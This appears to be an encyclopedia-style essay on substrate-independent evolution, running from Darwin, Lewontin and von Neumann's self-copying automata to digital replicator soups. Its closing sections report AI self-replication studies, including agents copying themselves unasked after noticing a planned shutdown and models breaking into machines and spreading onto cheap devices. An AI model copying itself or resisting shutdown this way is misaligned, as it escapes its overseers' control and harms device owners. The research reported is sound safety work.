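# Digital Darwinism: the history and governance of evolution in machines

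## What evolution requires, and how it was separated from biology

Evolution by natural selection changes the make-up of a population when some members leave more offspring than others and pass on the traits that helped them. Charles Darwin published the theory in 1859 to account for plants and animals, without knowing what genes were or how parents pass on traits. His argument did not depend on a particular material, and other people soon applied it to things that are not alive. Philosophers now use the term "substrate independence" (some say "substrate neutrality") for the claim that evolution can occur in any medium that supports copying, inherited differences and selection.

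Computers gave the claim practical importance, because programs, including AI models, are easy to copy and alter. What a model has learned is stored in its model weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights file has copied the model. Easy copying alone is not evolution, though people in computing often use the word loosely.

### Three conditions

Most discussions start from a short statement in *The Units of Selection*, where the American geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to its "logical skeleton". It has three conditions: members of a population differ, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve as long as all three hold.

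Variation means differences between members of a population, whether they arise by accident or by design. Inheritance means that a copy tends to resemble its parent more than it resembles others in the population. Selection occurs when some variants leave more copies than others because of their traits. Fitness is the expected number of offspring that can themselves reproduce.

Selection can occur without scarcity. Suppose two variants of a program start with 100 copies each on a network with plenty of room, and every round the slow variant multiplies by 1.1 and the fast one by 1.2. After ten rounds there are 100 × 1.1^10 ≈ 259 slow copies and 100 × 1.2^10 ≈ 619 fast ones, so the fast variant makes up about 70% of the population. The ratio of fast to slow grows by a factor of 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, every round, and the fast variant passes 99% in round 53, even though the number of slow copies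 never falls. Lewontin made the same point with two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds in more broth than they can use.

Suppose instead that programs do not inherit their speed. Each round's copies replace their parents, and each new copy is equally likely to be fast or slow, whatever its parent was. The 100 fast programs leave 120 copies and the 100 slow ones leave 110, but about 115 of these 230 copies are fast and 115 are slow, so the gain from that round is lost. After ten rounds there are about 809 programs, still split evenly between fast and slow. If inheritance is partial, with nine in ten copies matching their parent and one in ten becoming the other variant, the fast share rises to about 58% and stays there.

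Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance. It could be genetic or cultural, as long as parent and offspring correlate. He also did not specify what the members of the population must be, and most of the paper considers candidates, from molecules to whole populations. In the molecular case, Sol Spiegelman's laboratory had put strands of RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them, and copying errors produced strands that multiplied faster than the original. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled once a minute. The two strands therefore had equal fitness without the chemical and very unequal fitness with it, even though neither mixture contained anything most people would call alive.

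Lewontin's wording has flaws. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith went through them one by one, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, showed that fitness itself need not pass from parent to offspring. If tall individuals have more young in this generation, and height runs in families, then the next generation will be taller, even if being tall brings it no advantage at all. Counting offspring is also too crude. Suppose that two variants both reproduce by splitting in two, one of them every day and the other every second day. Each individual has exactly two offspring, yet after ten days a single founder has 1,024 descendants in the quick line and 32 in the slow one. Population biologists deal with this by solving

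1 = Σ λ^(−x) l(x) m(x)

for λ, the growth factor per day, where l(x) is the chance of living to age x, m(x) is the number of offspring at that age, and the sum runs over all ages. λ comes out as 2 for the quick variant and √2, about 1.41, for the slow one. Software can copy itself in seconds or sit on a disk for years, so for programs the timing may well matter more than the count.

These repairs do not undo the main step. In a textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith describes that step as a move from Darwin's generalisation about actual species to Lewontin's if-then statement. One can take any population and check whether it meets the "if".

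### Butler's mechanical kingdom

People had applied Darwin's ideas to machines long before anyone stated the conditions so concisely. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English settler who signed himself "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* proposed that machines formed a new kingdom beside the vegetable and the animal, and that this kingdom was advancing far faster than either.

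Butler offered the kind of evidence a naturalist would. In his account, the pocket watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive them to extinction. The little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe was a rudimentary organ. In early pipes it had been a broad, flat foot that kept the heat off the table, and it had dwindled once nobody needed it. Butler thought usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. He also thought human choice worked faster than nature, so machines carried fewer useless leftovers.

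Butler saw that reproduction was the gap in the argument. He wrote that machines depended on people for "the continuance of their species", and would do so until they acquired reproductive organs of a kind he could hardly imagine. He enlarged the letter in 1865, and it grew into three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). A fictional author in the novel replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, so a machine should not need to reproduce unaided either. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-reproducing automaton in the late 1940s.

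This answers that one objection rather well, because Lewontin's conditions don't require a thing to copy itself. But it leaves inheritance unclear. A steam engine does not get its traits from an earlier engine the way clover gets them from clover. Engineers work from drawings, borrow parts from unrelated machines and throw out whole designs at once, so it is hard to say which engine is the parent of which. It is also hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this, since his letter ends with a call to destroy every machine on earth.

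### Turing, and how much direction evolution can bear

Evolution entered computing as a way to reduce the work of writing a program. The mathematician Alan Turing wanted a machine that could pass for a human in a text conversation. Turing (1950) guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits, and estimated that sixty people working at his own speed might write it in fifty years. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a simple program, a "child machine", and educating it. The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and keep the better one.

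Turing drew an explicit parallel with evolution, in which the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than biological evolution for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can measure it sooner. The experimenter also does not have to wait for a helpful mutation to arise by chance, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it".

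That last remark raises a recurring objection that the process is not Darwinian if an intelligent person chooses the changes. Some definitions exclude such a process because they require variation to be random. Godfrey-Smith leaves that requirement out. He argues that selection can act on variation that points in a useful direction, but that selection then explains less of the result. In the extreme case, an experimenter knows exactly which change is needed and makes it in every machine, so the whole population improves without any variant out-reproducing another. Much present-day work on AI falls short of that extreme. An engineer who fine-tunes a model, training a finished model further on chosen data to change its behaviour, knows fairly well which direction is wanted but much less about what else will change.

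Godfrey-Smith later turned this into a general scheme. His book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats "Darwinian" as a matter of degree, with clear cases at one end and marginal ones at the other. Where a population falls depends partly on how faithfully offspring resemble parents, how much variation there is, and how far one member's success in reproducing comes at the expense of others. It also depends on what he calls continuity, which means that similar members have similar fitness, so a population can improve by small steps. Large neural networks have more continuity than hand-written code, because a network usually behaves almost as before when one of its numbers changes slightly, while an ordinary program often fails to run when one character changes. The last factor is whether differences in success come from the members' own traits or from their circumstances.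 A model that spreads because its maker also owns a popular phone owes its success to circumstance, and a population full of such cases is closer to the marginal end.

On this graded view, the question "is it evolution or design?" has no single answer for most of the cases that matter here, but it can be divided into narrower questions that can be answered by measurement.

### Blind variation

In a 1960 paper on creative thought, the American psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that every real increase in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention, that is, from trying things without knowing which will work and keeping those that do. This would include how Turing's clever experimenter became clever. Campbell's argument is almost a matter of logic. Learning something new means going beyond what one already knows, so existing knowledge cannot guide the learner there.

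Much search nevertheless looks guided, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* sets out Campbell's explanation. An animal with eyes can find a wall without walking into it. Vision replaces blind groping, but vision itself arose through variation and selection, as did every other such shortcut. By this account, the experimenter's hunch about a good mutation in Turing's case is a stored result of earlier trials, his own or someone else's.

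The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton spent decades developing the theory and later decided that he had distorted it. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, reports that Campbell's 1960 paper did not cite Darwin, and that Campbell never said blind variations had to be random. A systematic search through every possibility is orderly but still blind. Simonton also supplied the definition that Campbell had left out. An idea is "sighted" to the degree s = p × u × v, where p is the probability that someone tries the idea straight away, u is how useful it is, and v is how well the person knew its usefulness beforehand, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer who goes straight to the right fix, knowing that it is right, scores 1. If the same engineer had only a fair hunch (p = 0.5, v = 0.5), s would fall to 0.25. In principle, s measures how directed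 a variation is, but there is no obvious way to measure p and v for a real engineer.

Campbell's 1960 account of creative thought was not simply borrowed from biology. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain had described creative thought in similar terms in 1855, four years before Darwin published. Simonton notes that Darwin bought Bain's book but never read it. Campbell later acknowledged the connection to biology more openly, telling fellow psychologists in an address that his theory was "a hard-line neo-Darwinian one for both biological and social evolution".

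Critics complained that the theory was true by definition. If "new knowledge" means knowledge that nothing could have guided one to, the search for it must be blind. Gary Cziko, an educational psychologist sympathetic to Campbell, took the complaint seriously and looked for counterexamples. In *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of a 1995 book, he found several cases where one thing comes to fit another without selection among variants. A locksmith can press a blank key into a lock and file it down where the lock has marked it. A computer gains a new ability when someone copies a program onto it. A neural network learns by backpropagation, a procedure that works out from each error which way to adjust the network's connections.

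Standard training of a neural network adjusts a single set of weights, step by step, in the direction that reduces the error. People do say that a model "evolved" during training, but by Lewontin's conditions it did not, because the process has no population and no offspring. Cziko argued that selection still plays a part, since such networks get stuck on poor solutions and then need a random restart. That was a fair comment on the small networks of 1995 but is much less true of large ones. His reply about copying holds up better. He argued that copying a program only moves a solution that somebody still had to find by trial and error. He conceded that Campbell went too far if Campbell meant that every process that produces fit must work by selection. Campbell's own final position was softer too. In a paper that the psychologist Mark Bickhard finished after Campbell's death, Bickhard and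 Campbell (2003) say only that such fit is "in general, best explicable" by variation and selection.

### Replicators and interactors

Lewontin had asked which populations can evolve, and the zoologist Richard Dawkins went on to ask what lasts long enough to benefit from evolution. An organism dies, and sexual reproduction breaks up its particular combination of genes, but a gene can survive in copies for a million years. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins called such a thing a replicator. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he chose a new word partly so that the principle would cover more than genes. He later defined a replicator as "any entity in the universe of which copies are made", and he offered memes, units of culture that pass from brain to brain, as a second kind. A narrower sense is useful for machines, in which a replicator is anything whose nature affects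 how many copies of it are made. Copying has to be faithful for the same reason as in the coin-toss example above, because a replicator that changes too much between copies loses any advantage before it can add up.

In 1983 Dawkins went further in an essay called "Universal Darwinism". Living things are complex in ways that suit them to their surroundings, as an eye is suited to seeing. He argued that cumulative selection, in which each generation builds on the last, is the only known process that could in principle produce such complexity without a designer. He concluded that any life on other planets also evolved by natural selection.

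Dawkins's claim runs in the opposite direction to Lewontin's, though the two are easily confused. Lewontin held that evolution follows wherever its conditions are met, while Dawkins held that selection must have produced any adapted complexity we find. Someone could accept Lewontin's claim and reject Dawkins's, and machine learning gives some reason to do so, since training produces complicated, well-fitted behaviour by a means other than selection. *Universal Darwinism*, a talk at the Cambridge Philosophical Society, tested Dawkins's thesis on machine learning, among other things, and defended a weaker version, that adaptation always needed some interplay of variation and selection at some point in the system's history. This seems about right for neural networks, whose designers evolved and arrived at their methods by much trial and error. Judging whether AI systems could evolve from here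 on requires only Lewontin's claim.

Dawkins also worried about how far the idea would be taken. In a 2008 newspaper article, quoted in the blog post *Richard Dawkins warns about Universal Darwinism* (2014), he objected to "the uncritical dragging of some garbled version of natural selection" into every field of discussion. He wrote that the fittest firms may survive in the market, but he urged caution about taking the comparison too far. The complaint is fair, and anyone who says that chatbots or companies evolve should be able to identify the parents and the offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the example of a kindergarten class choosing among coloured candies. The children select, but nothing evolves, because candies do not reproduce and so have no lineage, meaning a line of descent from an ancestor through its copies and their copies.

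The philosopher David Hull thought that Dawkins had used the word "replicator" for two roles. A gene makes copies of itself, and it also affects its own chances of being copied through the body it helps to build. Hull kept "replicator" for the thing copied and in 1980 proposed "interactor" for the thing that affects those chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as something that "interacts, as a cohesive whole, directly with its environment" in such a way that some replicators get copied more than others. Dawkins already called bodies "vehicles", but he saw them mostly as carriers of genes, whereas Hull's interactors have behaviour that does not reduce to their genes.

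The distinction applies well to AI. The weights file is a replicator. People usually use and judge an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Two agents with identical weights can behave quite differently because they have different instructions or tools. If users drop one and keep the other, selection has acted on the agent, and it may spread a set of instructions rather than the weights.

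Godfrey-Smith doubts that evolution needs replicators. A replicator must be copied faithfully in some absolute sense, while evolution needs only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen individuals. Human populations, for example, evolve even though children are far from copies of either parent.

*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) drops reproduction as a requirement too. It simulates two types of unit, A and B, which never produce offspring. The local environment generates them at random. While a unit exists, it alters that environment in ways that make units of its own type more likely to appear. All units die at once at regular intervals, but their alterations remain and bias which type appears next. In these simulations, the type that modifies its surroundings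 more strongly can win even against a competitor that lasts longer. Papale, Kulish and colleagues replace inheritance with "memory", which they define as any stability over time in a population's mix of types, whatever its cause.

The result is ingenious but limited. The model has two fixed types and no mutation, so it shows one type displacing another but not a new trait being built up, which according to the paper would require more modelling. One could also object that the altered environment acts as a parent. Still, this picture fits manufactured things better than the standard one does. Factories made Butler's steam engines, other engines did not, and factories make more of whatever has sold well.

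### Artificial life and the algorithm

For most of this history the argument was about words, because nobody had a population of machines to study. In September 1987 the computer scientist Christopher Langton brought researchers together at Los Alamos, New Mexico, for the first workshop on what he called artificial life. Langton claimed that life is a property of how matter is organised, not of the matter itself. Biology had studied only one example, the carbon-based life on Earth. If he was right, researchers could make others in a computer and compare them. Lewontin and Dawkins had said that evolution could happen elsewhere, and Langton now proposed to make it happen. Some in the new field held that the results would be alive and not just models of living things, but one can take up the experiments without accepting that claim.

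The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the most quoted argument that evolution should not depend on a particular material. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he described natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure made of simple, mindless steps that reliably gives a certain kind of result. Long division is an algorithm, and it works equally well in pencil, ink or skywriting because its power comes from its logical structure. If natural selection is also an algorithm, it will run on anything that can carry out the steps. Dennett called this substrate neutrality.

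The argument is sound, but it shows only that changing the material makes no difference if the steps still happen. Whether they happen in a given material, how fast, and with how many errors are factual questions whose answers depend heavily on the material.

Two years later the historian George Dyson borrowed Butler's title for a book, *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997). He added little to the theory, but his focus on the network was new. Butler had thought about separate machines, and Turing about a single machine under a teacher. Dyson considered programs that spread because they are useful to computers and their owners, computers that multiply because there are programs to run on them, and an intelligence that might arise from the whole network without anyone having designed it. His case is historical and suggestive. It draws on the lives of people who had partly anticipated the idea,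 and it includes no test that could show it to be wrong.

### Three uses of the same words

By the 1990s people in several fields were talking about evolving programs, and they did not all mean the same thing.

In evolutionary computing, "evolution" means a method of search. An engineer writes a scoring rule, generates a population of candidate designs, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the best. When the search is over, the engineer keeps the best design and deletes the rest. The method is most useful on problems with many good-but-not-best solutions, where a single searcher would get stuck. Cziko points out that it is useless to a thief guessing the PIN of a stolen bank card, since a wrong guess gives no hint about which of the 10,000 numbers to try next, and unnecessary for finding the right amount of fertiliser, where one simply adds more until the yield drops. "Fitness"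 here means the score, which reverses the biological order. In nature a variant counts as fit because it can be expected to leave many offspring, whereas here the engineer gives a design many offspring because it scored well.

Researchers in artificial life wanted to study evolution itself, so they removed the scoring rule or at least reduced its role. They usually study digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time or memory, as in the systems Tierra and Avida. Fitness is then whatever makes a program leave more copies, which may surprise the person who set up the experiment. A program that multiplies very well but does nothing useful can be a finding for these researchers, though an engineer would consider it a failure.

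People who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, use the evolutionary vocabulary to forecast. They start from Lewontin's if-then statement and ask whether AI systems will come to meet its conditions. If the systems do, traits that help a system spread will become more common whether or not they are good for people, even without malice from the system or anyone else.

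The geneticist Walter Bodmer accepts the general principle and draws a reassuring conclusion from it. In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022), he recalls a meeting at which the Nobel-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg and two founders of AI, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. Bodmer answered that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. He wrote that computers that cannot replicate can never be an existential threat, unless they set off a nuclear explosion by accident.

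Bodmer is right to put replication at the centre, but evolution does not require replication to happen "completely without human intervention". In the same essay he gives an engineered virus as an example of something that really would be dangerous, because it can reproduce. But a virus relies on its host's cells to reproduce, much as Butler's clover relies on the bee. A program that people copy because they like it or profit from it would also meet the three conditions, as long as its copies resembled it and its variants differed in how often people copied them. Autonomy would greatly affect how easily people could stop the process, but that is a separate question from whether the program evolves.

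The if-then statement is secure, so the argument over AI is about whether AI meets its condition. In 2026 this has become a dispute over "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

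## How a machine can copy itself

Butler could hardly imagine what a machine's reproductive organs would look like. Plants and animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, but there is reason to suspect that machines can't. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, because its builder has to put into it both the shape of the part and the means of making it. If makers are always more complicated than what they make, each machine in a line of machines that build machines has to be simpler than the one before. In the late 1940s John von Neumann tried to work out how plants and animals avoid this.

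Von Neumann suspected that there was a threshold, "a minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). An automaton below it builds only simpler ones, while an automaton above it can build others at least as complex as itself. He never defined complication exactly, beyond calling it the potential to do things. But he was sure that the threshold had to do with self-reproduction, and he designed a machine that would lie above it.

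### One description, two uses

Suppose a machine can build anything it has a description of. To build itself, it needs a description of itself, which it carries on a tape. But the tape is part of the machine, so a complete description would have to include a description of the tape, which would include a description of that description, and so on without end. A tape cannot hold a full description of a tape its own length plus the rest of the machine.

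Von Neumann's solution was to use one tape in two ways. His machine has a constructor, A, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes, a copier, B, which duplicates any tape without interpreting it, and a controller, C, which runs the other two in the right order. If φ(X) denotes the description of X, the machine starts as A + B + C carrying the tape φ(A + B + C). The controller first has the constructor read the tape and build a new A + B + C, which has no tape yet. It then has the copier duplicate the tape symbol by symbol, puts the duplicate into the new machine and starts that machine. There are now two machines, each consisting of A + B + C and φ(A + B + C). The tape doesn't describe itself, and doesn't need to, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it.

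The same trick works in English:

Write the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this line writes out the line itself. The quoted words are the tape, and the reader writes them once without quotation marks, as the new instruction, and once within them, as the new tape. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. Quines exist in every general-purpose programming language, which follows from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in logic. Zhang and colleagues derive the possibility of self-reproducing automata from the same theorem. Living cells also use their description twice. They translate DNA into proteins, and they copy it in a separate process. Von Neumann worked out this logic before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

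The scheme also shows how a machine could evolve. Suppose the machine carries further equipment, D, that plays no part in copying, so that its tape reads φ(A + B + C + D). If an accident changes the tape so that it describes a slightly different D′, the constructor builds D′ into the offspring and the copier passes on the altered tape, so every later machine in that lineage has D′ too. If the accident damages D itself but not the tape, the offspring are normal. If it changes the part of the tape that describes A, B or C, the offspring will usually be unable to build or to copy, and the lineage ends. So nearly all lasting change has to accumulate in D. Biology is similar in that the genetic code by which cells read their DNA has hardly changed across all known life, while what the DNA codes for has changed enormously.

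Von Neumann worked out the details for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes state by a rule that depends only on its neighbours. His cells had 29 possible states. He died in 1957 with the work unfinished, and nobody published a full working version until 1995, when Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili programmed one with 32 states per cell. Its body occupied 6,329 cells and its tape 145,315, and it needed 63 billion steps to make a single copy. Von Neumann had shown that a machine could copy itself in principle, but almost any disturbance makes machines of this kind fall apart. They therefore have very little of what Godfrey-Smith calls continuity, which makes them poorly suited to evolution.

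### Simpler copiers

A machine that copies itself is much easier to design if it does not also have to be able to build any other machine. In 1984 Christopher Langton, who later organised the first workshop on artificial life, described a small ring-shaped pattern that copies itself in a cellular automaton with only eight states. Signals run round the ring inside a protective sheath. They make an arm grow out of one side and turn corners until it closes on itself as a second ring, then flow into the new ring and start again. Like the instructions on von Neumann's tape, the signals both direct the building and get copied.

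The usual objection to Langton's loops is that they copy themselves and can do nothing else. Their signals can describe only a loop. They have no counterpart to von Neumann's D, the part that could change without harming reproduction, and a loop with altered signals will generally fail to close. A later version, the Evoloop, tolerates some changes and evolves a little, but it soon runs out of new forms. Crystals are a more extreme case, since a growing crystal only repeats its pattern layer after layer. The loops cleared up a confusion about von Neumann's threshold by showing that a thing can reproduce and still have no prospect of becoming more complex.

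Replicators also differ in how much of the copying machinery they contain. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that in von Neumann's and Langton's automata, the rules of the grid are simple and general, and the pattern itself contains the constructor. Most replicators get more help from their surroundings. Zhang and colleagues don't count copying a sheet of paper or a computer file as self-reproduction, because one takes a photocopier and the other an operating system with a copy command. Replicators can evolve without being so self-sufficient, as Butler's clover showed, but anyone who controls what they depend on can stop them.

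### Replicators that nobody wrote

Von Neumann and Langton designed their replicators, and Tierra and Avida started with organisms written by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether a replicator could arise from random bytes. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, in a minimal language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two pointers, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or form a loop. In every round, or epoch, the simulation pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the 128 bytes as a single program and cuts the result in half again. Instructions and data occupy the same bytes, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The simulation doesn't score or reward programs,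 but it mutates the occasional byte.

A replicator in this soup is a program that copies itself over whatever it encounters. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole soup, because thousands of copies of one string compress far better than random bytes, which hardly compress. Replicators took over within about 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs.

A replicator might have been in the soup from the start by luck. To test this, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped 1,000 other runs after 128 epochs, long enough for such a program to spread, and only three showed a takeover. A hand-written replicator planted in the soup took over in 22% of runs of that length, so a lucky start can explain very few of the takeovers in the long runs. Mutation was not essential either, since roughly half the runs with no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings ended in a takeover. The researchers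 concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

Two of the same researchers have since helped correct that conclusion. Compression shows when a replicator has taken over, which may be long after it first appeared, and many replicators die out before they spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, therefore built a direct detector, which runs a program through five generations amid random noise and checks how much of it survives. They then measured the average number of programs each method went through before it produced a replicator.

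| How the programs arise | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in the soup | 5 million |
| Fresh random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Fresh random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one further useful byte value made more common | 94,000 |

So blind sampling finds replicators faster than interaction does, provided that it draws on the right ingredients. People who already knew what a replicator needs chose the last two mixtures. With all byte values equally likely and only one byte in a hundred changing at a time, random mutation needed 440 million programs to find a replicator. Even with a good mixture, mutation alone can never fill the soup, because programs must interact to overwrite one another. Knierim and colleagues also ran soups in which they blocked programs from combining pieces that earlier programs had copied.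 Replicators still appeared but did not take over. Interaction therefore matters mainly for the spread of replicators, because chance is enough to produce the first one.

These replicators arose without a designer, but the outcome depends heavily on the language, which people did design. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself into its partner, and replicators took over almost every run within about 1,000 epochs. They also tried SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and then jumps to a place that depends on the result. No replicator arose by itself in billions of executions, though planted ones often took over the soup. The shortest replicator they managed to write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language.

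In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor from the 1970s. They spread 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each over 32 grids and gave the programs a task besides copying, which was to calculate a polynomial assigned to their grid. A program that failed the test on its polynomial took part in the next pairing with probability 0.3. One that passed did so with a probability between 0.7 and 1, which was higher if it used fewer steps. Even a program that passed spread only if its own code wrote it over its partner.

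Replicators emerged reliably within a million epochs. The early ones were long chains of instructions that copied two bytes at a time and took up all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved polynomials fell, because they had no room for other code and overwrote programs that did. Later they were replaced by a compact type that used a Z80 instruction for copying a whole block of memory. It needed only a few bytes for copying and could fill the rest with code for its polynomial. This is von Neumann's division of labour, although nobody planned it here. A small core does the copying, and the spare bytes act as D, where a change can improve the program's arithmetic without stopping it from reproducing. The compact programs also kept working after random errors more often than the long chains.

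In one control, Cicala and colleagues stopped success at the polynomials from affecting pairing, and the compact type still won, but more slowly. When they removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives from the language, the programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. This happened consistently when the programs had tasks, but without tasks the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs. In another control, the researchers supplied perfect copying as a built-in rule. Those populations solved more of the hard polynomials than populations that had to evolve their own copying, which suggests that built-in copying is better for solving problems.

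### What it takes to copy an AI model

These replicators were at most 64 bytes long. An AI model takes up gigabytes, and nobody expects one to assemble itself from noise. Whether a model that people have built can copy itself depends on what counts as a copy.

Copying a model's weights file is easy, but the copy does nothing until software loads it on a machine with enough memory. A new agent also needs the tools and instructions that go with the model. Keeping the copy running without human help is harder still, because somebody pays for the hardware and electricity it uses and can turn it off.

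Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether agents could start a new instance of themselves. They defined self-replication as making "a running, separated copy" of the system, with the same functions, on a device the system can access. This ruled out commercial models whose weights stay with the developer. An agent built on such a model could set up a second agent elsewhere, but both would stop if the developer switched off the service. The researchers therefore used models whose weights anyone can download.

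OpenAI and Google DeepMind had previously tested their models on separate skills that replication requires, and had reported that the models managed only a few of them. Pan and colleagues asked systems to carry out the whole replication without explaining how, and counted a trial as a success only if the copy was running and answered queries. Of 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. With only ten trials per system, a rate of 10% means one success and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the trend across models is better evidence than any single figure.

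The set-up raises a larger doubt. The researchers asked for the copying, which took place inside virtual machines on their own server, and nobody tried to prevent it. "No human intervention" means only that nobody stepped in between the request and the result. The copy also did not have to find or pay for a computer, or keep itself running. In some cases, however, Pan and colleagues saw a system copy itself unasked after it came across signs of a planned shutdown during unrelated work. Those cases are evidence about what a model might do as well as what it can do, though the researchers had built those scenarios too.

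Euronews (2026) reported in May that, in a later study by Palisade Research, an American group, models had broken into computers with planted security flaws, copied themselves there and used the copies to attack other machines.

Cybersecurity experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* objected that a model's size would be the main obstacle to self-replication outside a test. A large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data across a monitored company network would attract attention. The copy would then need powerful hardware to run on. This is a good objection for the largest models, but there are at least two ways round it.

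One way is to leave the weights where they are. *Personality self-replicators* considers agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few small text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model. Such an agent can reproduce by copying only the text files, but it cannot act unless some model answers its requests, so it depends more on outside resources. The essay does not treat these agents as a likely threat to humanity's existence but predicts that they will be about as hard to get rid of as computer viruses. The other way is to use a small model.

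### Anthropic's warning of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a warning about autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model sets itself up and spreads without human control. They wrote that small models "may be months away" from being able to do this on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Closing a data centre would not stop a model that spread this way.

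Their experiments tested parts of the process. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. They also split a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the boxes cost about $55 each and that none could hold the model alone. The split model ran very slowly, at 0.39 tokens per second according to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At that rate a page of about 400 tokens takes 17 minutes. If making one copy required 50,000 tokens of planning and commands, the boxes would need about a day and a half, which fits the "doubling time of days" that Zhou and Freeman expect. Even that would be fast enough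 to matter if nothing got in the way, because one device that doubled its numbers every three days would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two.

The most ambitious test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Among the freely downloadable models, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four trials out of five. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

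Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, replied that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote, and it still had not demonstrated what the headline claimed. Telling a model to spread is a reasonable way to test whether it can, although it provides no evidence that a model would do so unasked. The missing password is a more serious objection, and for that reason Zhou and Freeman themselves treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

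They also disclosed a limitation that seems to me more important than the password. GLM-5.2 completed the cycle, but the imitation devices were too small to run it, so it directed the copying from a separate server. By Pan and colleagues' definition this was not self-replication, because the machines that GLM-5.2 reached were not running GLM-5.2. The smaller models could run on cheap hardware but could not complete the cycle.

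The warning therefore rests on a forecast that one model will soon do both. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though The Dispute Index reports that they call this a rough estimate. The forecast is plausible because small models have improved quickly, but a trend in test scores is weak evidence of what they could do on devices that have passwords and owners. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to enter and also to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay".

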